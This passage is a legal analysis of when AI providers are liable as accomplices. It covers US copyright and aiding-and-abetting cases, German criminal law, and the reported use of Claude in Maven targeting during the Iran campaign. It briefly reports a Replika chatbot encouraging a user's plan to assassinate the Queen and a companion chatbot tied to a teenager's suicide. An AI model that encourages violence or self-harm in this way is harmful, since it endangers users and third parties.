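*Cox* is a copyright ruling. The Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. Judges created that liability, and the majority in *Cox* was unwilling to extend it. If a customer uses an AI model to infringe copyright, a provider accused of contributing to the infringement can rely on *Cox* directly. The ruling doesn't address whether a provider infringes copyright itself, for example by copying books to train a model.

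It is unsettled whether *Cox* protects providers against claims over violence. A provider could argue that a general-purpose model, like internet access, has a vast number of lawful uses, so knowledge should never be enough for liability without inducement or tailoring. If courts accepted this, P would not be liable in the reports variant. It might not be liable even in the adaptation variant if it had also received reports, since a model that ranks and locates people has lawful uses too, such as finding missing hikers.

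Courts have good reasons to reject the extension. The terrorism statute expressly covers knowing, substantial assistance, and many American states have their own rules on aiding and abetting. Thomas also wrote the opinion in *Taamneh*, where he balanced help against knowledge, and his opinion in *Cox* neither mentions that case nor suggests he was changing it. The practical consequences also differ. Cutting off a connection can leave a whole household without internet because of one person's downloads, while P can refuse D's location requests and keep the rest of the service running.

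Still, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the supplier in *Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson* and *Cox*. P's lawyers would fairly point out that the Court has repeatedly refused to hold companies liable for knowing about misuse and doing too little to stop it.

### A manual for murder

In the United States, a supplier of information has another defence under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, including much dangerous speech. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. A pamphlet arguing that landlords deserve to die is therefore normally lawful.

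In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the relatives of three murder victims sued a small publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders. In 1993, Lawrence Horn had hired James Perry to kill Horn's former wife and their disabled son in Maryland. Perry killed both of them and the boy's nurse, following many of the detailed instructions in *Hit Man*, a book he had bought from Paladin.

A trial judge dismissed the claim on free-speech grounds, but a federal appeals court reinstated it. The court distinguished advocating murder in the abstract from teaching someone how to carry it out. Detailed instructions can be a form of help, as a weapon can, and a defendant isn't immune just because the help came in words. For the same reason, a lookout has no free-speech right to tell burglars that the police have left.

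To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded for the purposes of its motion that it had intended criminals to use the book and had assisted Perry. Few AI companies would make such an unusual concession. The judges also recognised that the First Amendment might in some circumstances prevent liability based only on knowledge that readers could misuse information. Without such a limit, crime reporters and publishers of chemistry textbooks could be held liable. Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury decided whether it would have been liable without the concession.

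A location that P's model sends to D is easier to treat as assistance than a book is, because it answers one customer's question about one person. Paladin sold the same text to every reader, including crime novelists and the merely curious. The location also adds little to public debate, and punishing P for supplying it would hardly deter anyone from writing about surveillance. But P's intent is much harder to prove than Paladin's, because nobody at P wrote or read the output, while somebody at Paladin chose to publish a manual for contract killers.

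### Rulings on what chatbots write

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) is an early analysis of liability for model output, covering defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death. It uses examples from tests in which researchers try to make models produce harmful text. It predicts that plaintiffs will face many obstacles, including the difficulty of assigning a state of mind to anyone when a model generates the words.

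Henderson and colleagues also found that liability can depend on how engineers design a system. Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, so a system that only quotes existing web pages has a better claim to this protection than one that composes new text. The researchers opposed giving AI companies complete immunity but also warned against broad liability. They wanted the law to encourage specific technical work that makes models safer.

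In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled as it did partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the accusation. The same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. A mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The judge declined to decide, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let the mother pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted the chatbot company.

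The claim against Google matters for P because it concerned a company further up the supply chain. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling shows only that the allegations were strong enough for the case to continue. Neither lawsuit involved a user who hurt someone else.

An English criminal case did involve a plan to hurt someone else. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a Replika companion chatbot that he meant to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him in royal grounds, carrying a crossbow. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Krook writes that the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement had contributed to the crime but did not focus on the liability of the company behind it. A person who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English law counts even slight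 encouragement. But an accessory must also intend to assist or encourage the crime, and it would be hard to show that anyone at Replika did.

### Accepting a risk under German law

Under German law, intent can include accepting a foreseen risk, and this also applies to accomplices. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines what this means for the people behind image generators. Prosecutors and legal scholars separately analysed a set of hypothetical cases, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

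German criminal law treats a user who deliberately generates abuse images as the main offender, and a person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. It doesn't punish companies, so for a commercial model that person would be the company's legal representative. A prosecutor must show that the representative at least accepted the risk that users would generate such images, because negligence isn't enough for this offence.

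If another company modifies a model before releasing it, responsibility shifts mainly to that company, because the original developer is further from the user. A model whose stated purpose includes nudity makes intent easier to prove, and one built to generate abuse images leaves little doubt about intent. The quality of the safeguards is especially important. If they meet the state of the art and reduce the risk to a tolerable level, a conviction for aiding and abetting is unlikely. Weak or missing safeguards may show that the provider accepted the risk.

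When safeguards have to be good enough depends on how the model is released. For a downloadable model, they must be good enough when the user downloads it, which may be long after publication. A provider that hosts its model must keep the safeguards current for every request and act promptly if it learns of specific abuse. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to host their models, because hosting gives them more control.

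A ban in the terms of use doesn't protect the provider by itself, and a prosecutor could even cite it as evidence that the provider foresaw the abuse. The ban does prove awareness, but forbidding a crime hardly shows that the provider accepted the risk of it. That depends on what else the provider did. A company that bans abuse images and also invests heavily in preventing them has a good argument that it didn't accept the risk.

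If releasing a model while aware that some users will misuse it were enough for liability, every large provider would be an accomplice, and so would a company that sells millions of kitchen knives. The analysis avoids this result by giving great weight to state-of-the-art safeguards. In practice, prosecutors would then be judging whether the provider took adequate precautions, which is close to a negligence question even though the offence requires intent.

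German courts also limit liability for ordinary business services. In a 2000 case about bank employees whose customers evaded tax, the Federal Court of Justice held that a helper who merely thinks a crime is possible is usually not guilty. The helper can be guilty if they know that the customer's activity is aimed entirely at crime, or if they recognise a very high risk of crime and help anyway. A general-purpose provider would surely rely on this rule, which brings German law closer to the American treatment of ordinary merchants.

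Mojica-Hanke and colleagues offer an interpretation that courts may not share, and they knew of no pending criminal case against a generative AI provider. As a precedent for such a case, they describe the 1998 conviction of the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary. A Munich court gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence because customers had reached child abuse images through the internet service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

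### The four tests compared

The table applies each test to the reports variant, in which P keeps providing a standard service after credible reports of torture. The German entry assumes that a court would have jurisdiction and would extend the reasoning about abuse images to torture.

| Test | Contribution | Knowledge | Intent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16, by analogy | Significant, but not necessarily essential | The facts that make the act wrongful | Disputed; on Milanovic's reading, practical certainty is enough | P is an accomplice if a court accepts the analogy and finds a matching obligation |
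| *Taamneh* | Substantial; strong help can offset weaker evidence of knowledge, and the reverse | General awareness of its role, and knowing assistance | Conscious and culpable participation | The platforms won; P's liability is uncertain because it knows a lot but gives only standard service |
| *Cox*, for copyright | Inducement, or a service tailored to infringement | Not enough alone | Intent that people use the service to infringe, proved only by inducement or tailoring | Cox won; P would win too, but only if courts extended the rule beyond copyright |
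| German criminal law, following Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | Any real support for the offence, such as access to the model | Awareness that the crime is possible | Accepting that risk can be enough, with limits for ordinary business services | P's legal representative could be guilty if he or she knew of the reports and let the service continue |

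## Models used in military targeting

The running case closely resembles a real one. In 2026, the US military used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in its campaign against Iran, through a program built by the software company Palantir. Anthropic corresponds to P, Palantir to D and the military to the agency. Unlike in the invented case, Anthropic also had its own contract with the military, and its model ran on classified systems that Anthropic couldn't see into.

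### Claude and Maven in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir's Maven Smart System used classified satellite and surveillance data to help the military choose and prioritise targets in real time, according to three people familiar with the program cited in a Washington Post report carried by The News. Claude was part of the program. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that Claude and Maven were combined in late 2024 and that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations.

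*Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, Bloomberg, 2026) reported that US Central Command used Maven, with Claude and other AI tools, to help generate "points of interest" and speed up operations. By 6 April, the command had struck 13,000 targets.

It is much less clear what Claude did inside Maven. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, wrote in early March that the details weren't public. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the military used language models in Iran to identify and prioritise targets, but they describe these models as one element among many, alongside the image-recognition systems the Pentagon has used in targeting since 2021. A report that Maven picked a target therefore doesn't establish that Claude chose it.

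### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that relied on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed but the military hadn't adequately updated its record.

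Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and a UN mission cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). The Pentagon hasn't published its review. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, although Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence.

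Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he didn't know what role Claude or any other AI had played in the strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

### What Anthropic could see and change

Amodei's ignorance is plausible. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the military gets Claude. Anthropic delivers Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, to the military or a main contractor. The military and outside cloud companies test it before use. Anthropic can't read the prompts. A monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. Anthropic also can't alter or shut down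 a deployed model and can only train a new one to replace it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. A senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, still cited the executive's question as one reason to treat Anthropic as a security risk. Other suppliers, who already had an incentive not to find out how military customers use their models, may now be more hesitant to ask.

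### "Any lawful use"

Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop either limit, and on 27 February, the day before the war began, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

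Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts under different statutes, with opposite results. On 27 August, the California court set aside one designation as illegal and as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access deployed models. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic's influence over Claude was a risk regardless of the company's motives, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

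The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

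The two rulings are compatible on the facts about control. Anthropic can't stop a copy that the military already has, but it decides how to train the next version and whether to deliver it. Whether Anthropic is an accomplice to a strike therefore depends mainly on what its staff knew when they delivered or supported the model, possibly months before the strike.

The disputed clause matters less to complicity than it seems to, because even the Pentagon's wording, "lawful use", doesn't permit an unlawful strike. But under that wording the military judges what is lawful, and a supplier that doesn't see the prompts or the targets has little basis for disagreeing.

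### Who answers for a target

On 13 March, Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights, the Abolitionist Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed a brief supporting neither side in the California case (Tech Justice Law, *TJL & Human Rights Organizations File Brief in Anthropic v. DOW*, 2026). They argue that Claude was already helping the military commit war crimes in Iran, and that Anthropic and its corporate officers therefore risk prosecution. They also argue that AI has cut the time between identifying and attacking a target from days or weeks to seconds, making human approval a formality.

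Palantir holds that targeting decisions belong to militaries. Amodei comes close to this view when he says that policy must be left "in the hands of the military decision makers". They are right that the military is the principal, but that doesn't settle whether its supplier is an accomplice.

The government objects to suppliers having any say in how the military uses their technology. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more carefully that a military that depends on a vendor's technology is at risk if the vendor can cut it off, change it or attach conditions to its use, whether or not the vendor means any harm. That risk is a good reason for a military to choose another supplier, but a supplier with no say may still be responsible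 for what it knowingly helps to do.

In June, human rights groups and individuals called on companies and States to stop providing AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) rejects the idea that human approval or technical safeguards can currently make such systems acceptable. The demand goes well beyond complicity because, much like an arms embargo, it would stop the supply before anyone had shown that a particular customer committed a particular wrong.

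### The military's own wrong

Anthropic can't be an accomplice unless the United States did something unlawful. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. Deliberately bombing a school full of children is a war crime. Bombing it by mistake often isn't, but the State still breaks the law if it failed to take a feasible precaution, such as checking an old record against a recent photograph.

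This distinction matters because a breach by the State is enough for Article 16, whereas a prosecutor who charges a company's employees must prove a crime. The reported causes of the Minab strike, such as outdated images and too few staff, suggest careless targeting. The UN mission went further and found grounds to believe that someone committed a war crime, but a conviction would require stronger proof.

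Shoker and Dorsey cite the monitoring group Airwars, which counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the campaign. Lawful attacks can also kill civilians, so the total doesn't show how many died in unlawful ones.

The pace of the strikes also does not prove that nobody checked the targets. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people work at once. With the work split equally, 100 teams would have had almost two and a half hours per target, and ten teams would have had about 14 minutes. Officers may also have checked many of the targets before the war began. Showing that review was a formality would require knowing how many people reviewed targets, when they did so, and how often they rejected a recommendation.

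The war itself might also have been unlawful. The UN Charter forbids States to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. If neither exception applied, every strike was part of an unlawful use of force, even one that hit a missile battery and harmed no civilians.

### Did Claude contribute?

The best evidence would be a record showing that Claude put the school on a target list, moved it up the list, or wrote a summary that an officer relied on. Any of these could be a significant contribution, as supplying a prisoner's whereabouts is in Milanovic's example. If another part of Maven recommended the site and Claude only tidied up the wording, Claude's contribution would be incidental. The monitoring tool records scores for prompts, so some trace of how the military used Claude should exist, but the military controls it.

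One could also argue that AI might have made no difference at Minab. If the military's database already listed the site as a target, a human planner who trusted that record might have chosen the site too.

But Claude could have contributed by making the targeting faster. Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that it would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out the US and Israeli strikes in that way without AI. He was talking about AI in general, so his remark doesn't show how much of the speed came from Claude. Speed also helps with lawful attacks. It contributes to careless ones if the system gives officers more targets than they can examine, and they drop checks they would otherwise have made as a result. The review reportedly found overreliance on AI, which suggests that this may have happened, though the finding doesn't identify which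 model they relied on.

If the wrong is the war itself, a contribution is much easier to show. Claude was part of a system that helped the military attack thousands of targets, and nobody would have to trace Claude's contribution to the attack on any particular one.

### What did Anthropic know?

Before the war, Anthropic knew that its terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, and it may well have known that Maven was a targeting system. Such use can be entirely lawful, and knowing about it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic expected officers to attack a school or skip necessary checks.

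From March, the company had far more reason to worry. Newspapers had reported Claude's role in Maven, and the human rights organisations had filed their brief in Anthropic's own lawsuit, so it could hardly claim not to know of the allegations. But knowing of them would not be enough. Milanovic's reading of Article 16, applied by analogy, would require someone at Anthropic to be practically certain that the military was committing or would commit such wrongs and that Claude would help.

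The large number of strikes does little to supply that certainty when the main doubt is about how the military works. If one strike in every 1,000 was unlawful and relied on Claude, the chance of at least one such strike among 13,000 independent strikes would be more than 99.99%, and under the approach in *Orić* Anthropic wouldn't need to know which one it was. But Anthropic didn't know the rate. If it thought there was an even chance that the military's checks were good enough to prevent all such strikes, it would put the chance of at least one at only about 50%, however many strikes there were.

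The case lacks evidence that anyone at Anthropic knew how officers reviewed Claude's outputs. A published Pentagon review could provide evidence of such knowledge in any future case. If the review found that officers had routinely approved Claude's recommendations without checking them, and Anthropic then delivered another model for the same process, the case would be close to the reports variant. Better procedures at Central Command, however, would give Anthropic a reason to believe the problem had been fixed.

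Anthropic's lack of access to the prompts isn't wilful blindness by itself, since the military's secrecy rules prevent the company from seeing them. It would be different if officials offered to explain what Claude did at Minab and Anthropic's managers declined because they feared the answer. The company has clearance to work on top-secret projects, so it couldn't easily claim that nobody there was allowed to hear the explanation.

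Some of Anthropic's later help was also not fully voluntary. Hegseth's announcement required it to continue its services for up to six months, and President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition. A court might blame a company less for continuing under threat, even though the threat doesn't change what the company knows.

### Does a matching obligation exist?

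War crimes law binds civilians as well as soldiers, so it would apply to an Anthropic employee who knowingly helped with a deliberate attack on civilians. International criminal courts differ on whether an accomplice must also want the attack to happen.

Careless targeting is different because the duty to take precautions falls on a party to the conflict and on those who plan or decide on its attacks. Anthropic is neither, and carelessness alone generally isn't a war crime. The ban on using force applies even less directly to a company, because it binds States, and the related crime of aggression covers only people who can direct what a State does. So the condition is easiest to meet for a deliberate attack, which has the weakest public evidence. It is hardest to meet for the use of force, which is the wrong Claude most clearly contributed to if the war was unlawful.

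This weakens the brief's warning about prosecution. American prosecutors work for the government that ran the campaign. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the International Criminal Court, so the court could probably act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case. A prosecutor in a third country could more realistically bring a case, but would need evidence that the US military keeps secret.

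### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Amnesty International's statement also lists Microsoft among the companies that may have enabled Israel's data analysis in Gaza. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly reported that Israel's intelligence unit 8200 had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said it found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people there.

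Microsoft opened a new review. On 25 September, about seven weeks after the Guardian's report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said that the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records and hadn't read the customer's data. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

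This case resembles the reports variant, except that the supplier stopped. The Guardian had named the unit and the product, so Microsoft knew which records to check, and those records were informative even though they contained none of the calls. By analogy with Article 16, a few weeks of continued service during an honest investigation doesn't look like complicity, since one press report rarely makes a company practically certain. The later withdrawal doesn't show what Microsoft's staff knew before August.

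The withdrawal was narrow, like the boat-strike suspensions, and Microsoft continued other work for the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere soon after the first story appeared, so the withdrawal may not have protected many people. But it ended Microsoft's own contribution through those services. Anthropic couldn't have switched off the copy of Claude inside Maven in the same way.

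### Contract limits as protection and as evidence

Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, which gave it clear grounds to act once it had evidence. The ban would have done little to excuse Microsoft if it had confirmed the reported surveillance and kept providing the service.

Anthropic's limits are narrower. Neither covers targeting in which a human approves each strike, and Tech Justice Law objects that they also permit mass surveillance of non-citizens. The limits might still help Anthropic's defence, because if its managers honestly and reasonably believed that an officer would examine every target, they had less reason to expect careless strikes. The limit requiring a human decision works like a diplomatic assurance in that respect, and it has the same weakness, namely that Anthropic couldn't verify compliance. It also doesn't ensure that the officer decides carefully.

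A prosecutor could use the limits against Anthropic. The company told the Pentagon that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, so it knew that the model could make deadly mistakes. If officers approved targets without examining them, they would expose people to the danger that Anthropic had foreseen. But Anthropic had demanded that humans make the decisions because of that danger, which is evidence of caution as well as foresight. The prosecutor would still have to prove that Anthropic knew the human decisions had become a formality. Under Milanovic's lower standard for grave violations, knowing there was a substantial risk of this might be enough.

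Military customers can also refuse such limits. In its statement, Amnesty International mentions reports that Google and Amazon suspended their terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government. According to Fortune, OpenAI quickly reached a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic's talks broke down. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the Washington case, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk being designated a national security threat too.

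A more useful limit would give the supplier a right to information. For example, the military could agree to tell cleared staff at Anthropic whether Claude had contributed to a strike under investigation, and Anthropic could withhold the next version until it got an answer. Michael complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence of this beyond the usage limits themselves. Learning about a strike afterwards would give Anthropic no control over it, but Anthropic would then have knowledge it now lacks, and so a much weaker defence if it continued to supply the model.

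## How responsibility is divided, and what other standards would do

If a court finds that P knowingly helped the agency torture people, it must still decide how much of the victims' loss P must pay for. Under Article 16, an accomplice is responsible for giving the help, while the principal is responsible for the wrong itself. International law does not clearly settle whether this division means that P owes only part of the compensation.

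### What an accomplice owes

According to the commentary in the United Nations collection, an accomplice's responsibility depends on how much its help mattered. If the wrong could not have happened without the help, the whole injury can be legally attributed to both the accomplice and the principal. If the help was only incidental, the accomplice need not compensate the victim for everything that followed. It owes nothing if the wrong would clearly have happened anyway.

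Much help falls in between, and there the Commission's general rules on compensation favour the victim. When two causes combine to produce an injury, a State responsible for one of them normally pays for the whole injury, unless a separate part can be traced to the other cause. In *Corfu Channel*, the United Kingdom won its full claim against Albania although another State had laid the mines. The *Zafiro* arbitration of 1925 went further, in a case where the crew of a ship for which the United States was responsible had done a substantial part of the damage and others had done an unknown part. The tribunal held the United States liable for all of the damage, but awarded no interest because it was sure that others had done much of it.

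Article 47 applies when several States are responsible for the same wrongful act. It doesn't fit an accomplice well, because giving help is a separate wrong from the one it assists. The Commission also avoided a general rule of joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, who may then recover the others' shares from them. It barred victims from collecting more than their loss, but left open whether a State that pays can claim from the others.

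States have sometimes reached a similar result by agreement. Nauru sued Australia alone over damage to its phosphate lands, although Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had administered the island together. Australia agreed to pay an amount equal to Nauru's full claim, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute.

### Responsibility for a shared injury

*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) starts from the victim's injury rather than each State's act. If several States break the law and together cause an injury that can't be divided between them, each owes full compensation, and a State that pays can recover from the others. A State whose contribution was negligible owes at most a share. The main argument for requiring full compensation from each State is that victims can seldom bring every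 wrongdoer before the same court, and shouldn't have to prove how much harm each one did.

The principles also make it easier to show that a State was an accomplice, because they require only that it should have known the circumstances. A State that shares intelligence about people with a partner known for unlawful drone strikes could not plead ignorance. Nollkaemper and colleagues reject a requirement of intent because intent may be impossible to prove when governments act in secret. But they keep the requirement of a matching obligation, since they think that dropping both would make too many States responsible.

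Together, these rules are hard on a careless helper. A State that should have read a report about torture would owe the victim as much as one that read the report and kept helping. Its lesser fault would count only later, when the wrongdoers divided the compensation among themselves, and that would help little if the others couldn't or wouldn't pay. The exception for negligible help also creates a sharp jump in liability. A State that contributed 2% might owe 2%, while one that contributed 10% might owe everything.

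Some of the cases cited for full compensation support it only partly. In *Mothers of Srebrenica* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for denying men in a UN compound a 10% chance of escaping the killers. It measured the damage by that lost chance rather than making the Netherlands pay for the deaths. A helper's share can also be larger than the principal's. In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece*, the European Court of Human Rights set separate sums for each State and ordered Belgium, which had sent an asylum seeker to Greece, to pay considerably more than Greece, which had detained him in inhumane conditions.

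The principles aren't binding, and they cover only States and international organisations. They also have little case law to build on, since *Unravelling a paradox of shared responsibility* notes that international courts rarely apply even the settled rules on assistance. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020), which concentrates on cases where several States commit a single wrongful act, argues that the principles make the law more complicated than it already is. In *The articles on state responsibility and the guiding principles of shared responsibility*, Chimni (2020) objects that the drafters never challenged the Commission's Articles.

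The same argument has come up over climate change. In 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that the existing rules can deal with many responsible States, but left the division of responsibility to individual cases. Columbia Law School's *Shared blame, shared bill?* (2025) proposes joint and several liability, but acknowledges that this could make a small emitter pay for everyone and that States have no good forum for recovering money from each other. Finding a forum is easier for companies, because national courts regularly hear such claims, and companies can also settle the matter in their contracts.

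### Dividing 10 million

Suppose the agency used P's model to find a group of prisoners and tortured them, causing losses of €10 million. A court puts P's contribution at 30% and D's at 70%. It assigns no share to the agency because foreign States usually have immunity from such claims.

| | P owes only its share | P is liable for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| D can pay | The victims receive €3 million from P and €7 million from D | The victims receive €10 million from P, which recovers €7 million from D |
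| D is insolvent and pays nothing | The victims receive €3 million and lose €7 million | The victims receive €10 million, and P bears all of it |

If D can pay, P ends up losing €3 million under either rule. If D can't pay, the rule determines whether P or the victims lose the other €7 million. A good argument for putting that loss on P is that it chose D as a customer and could have asked for proof of insurance, while the prisoners had no say in who helped the agency find them. But P would then pay more than three times its share because another company couldn't pay, and victims would have a strong incentive to sue whichever supplier was richest.

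Leaving the agency out of the calculation also makes the result look better than it is. If the court put the agency's share at 50%, D's at 20% and P's at 30%, the victims would get only €5 million under separate liability, even if D were solvent. Under liability for the whole, P would pay €10 million, recover €2 million from D and bear the remaining €8 million. Torturers seldom pay, so in complicity cases the principal wrongdoer may well leave a larger shortfall than an insolvent deployer would.

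The 30% could describe either how many of the victims the model helped to find or how responsible P is for each victim's loss, and a court that confuses the two will get the wrong sum. Suppose there were ten victims, each with a loss of €1 million, and the agency found only three of them with P's model. The loss then divides by person, so P owes the other seven nothing and owes the three up to €3 million in total. If a court decided that P was also 30% responsible for each of those three losses, P would owe €900,000.

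### Negligence

All this assumes that P is an accomplice. By analogy with Article 16, P is an accomplice only in the reports variant. In the location and adaptation variants, the victims would need a rule that does not depend on knowledge.

The most familiar of these standards is negligence, under which P is responsible if it failed to take reasonable care to avoid a harm it should have foreseen. P is more likely to be found negligent in the adaptation variant, because engineers who connect a model to phone records for a security agency have an obvious chance to ask what happens to the people it finds. In the location variant, much depends on whether a careful provider would have noticed that D sold to an agency with a bad record.

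The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose that one in 100 customers selling people-finding software to security agencies will contribute to a loss of €10 million, and that a background check would prevent half of these losses. The check is then worth €50,000 per customer (€10 million × 1% × 50%), so P should do it if it costs €5,000. For a florist who uses the model to write greeting cards, the chance of such a loss might be one in 10 million, and the same check would be worth only 50 cents, so P can take reasonable care without investigating every customer.

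In practice P would have to guess these probabilities, and a court would assess them after the harm had occurred. P might find it cheaper to refuse all requests to locate people, including those from a charity that traces missing refugees. P would also argue, as OpenAI does in the Tumbler Ridge cases, that the law seldom holds one party liable for failing to prevent another's deliberate crime. The victims would reply that P did more than fail to prevent the crime, because its model supplied the locations.

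### Due diligence by infrastructure companies

A victim can usually claim for negligence only after being harmed. A regulator enforcing a duty of due diligence could act earlier by asking what precautions a company has taken. International law already places such duties on States.

*From Compute to Coercion* suggests that States could carry out their due diligence duties by regulating the companies that supply computing power. It addresses hostile acts between States, such as influence campaigns and AI-driven surveillance, that do damage without amounting to a use of force. States could require cloud companies to identify customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend access in particular cases. The proposal does not claim that international law binds these companies directly, so it does not need to find a matching obligation for them.

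The proposal would do little in the running case if P rents computers from a cloud company, because the cloud company would know P but might not know of D or the agency. It is more promising for downloadable weights, where the developer can no longer see how the model is used. If D rented computers to run a downloaded copy, the cloud company could know who D was and might notice what it was doing. An agency that used its own computers would still avoid this scrutiny.

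Lawful customers would give up some privacy, and a small cloud company would find it harder than a large one to pay staff to examine them. The proposal addresses this by adjusting the duties to the severity and likelihood of harm, what the company knows, and how much control and influence it has. That is sensible, but it leaves a small company unsure of its duties until a regulator specifies them.

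### Product liability

Product liability is stricter than negligence in one respect, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Product liability would apply to P in an unusual set of cases. If the model wrongly ranks a man near the top because of a coincidence in his phone records, and the agency tortures him as a result, he could argue that a defect contributed to his injury. P's ignorance of the torture would be no defence. But a dissident whom the model located correctly would have a much weaker claim, because the product did what it was supposed to do. She would have to argue that a model without safeguards against such uses is defective. Product liability might therefore help some victims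 in the location and adaptation variants and fail many in the reports variant, where P's conduct is worst.

The manufacturer must also be identified. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count as the manufacturer of the result. They would judge whether a modification is substantial by how much computing power it took and whether it added or increased a risk. On their account, the original developer generally isn't liable for risks that come only from how a customer uses the model, unless, for example, it failed to give adequate instructions or warn of known limitations. If D trained the model further on phone records, D could become the manufacturer. In the adaptation variant, P's own engineers did that work, so P would find it hard to pass the responsibility on.

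Hacker and Holweg also recommend keeping a copy of the original model. If the copy correctly answers a request that the modified model got wrong, the modification probably caused the error. They would let small and medium-sized companies follow simpler compliance procedures but would not reduce their liability. Keeping liability the same protects victims, but a small firm that fine-tunes a model would still have to insure against errors it may not be able to detect.

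### Duties fixed in advance

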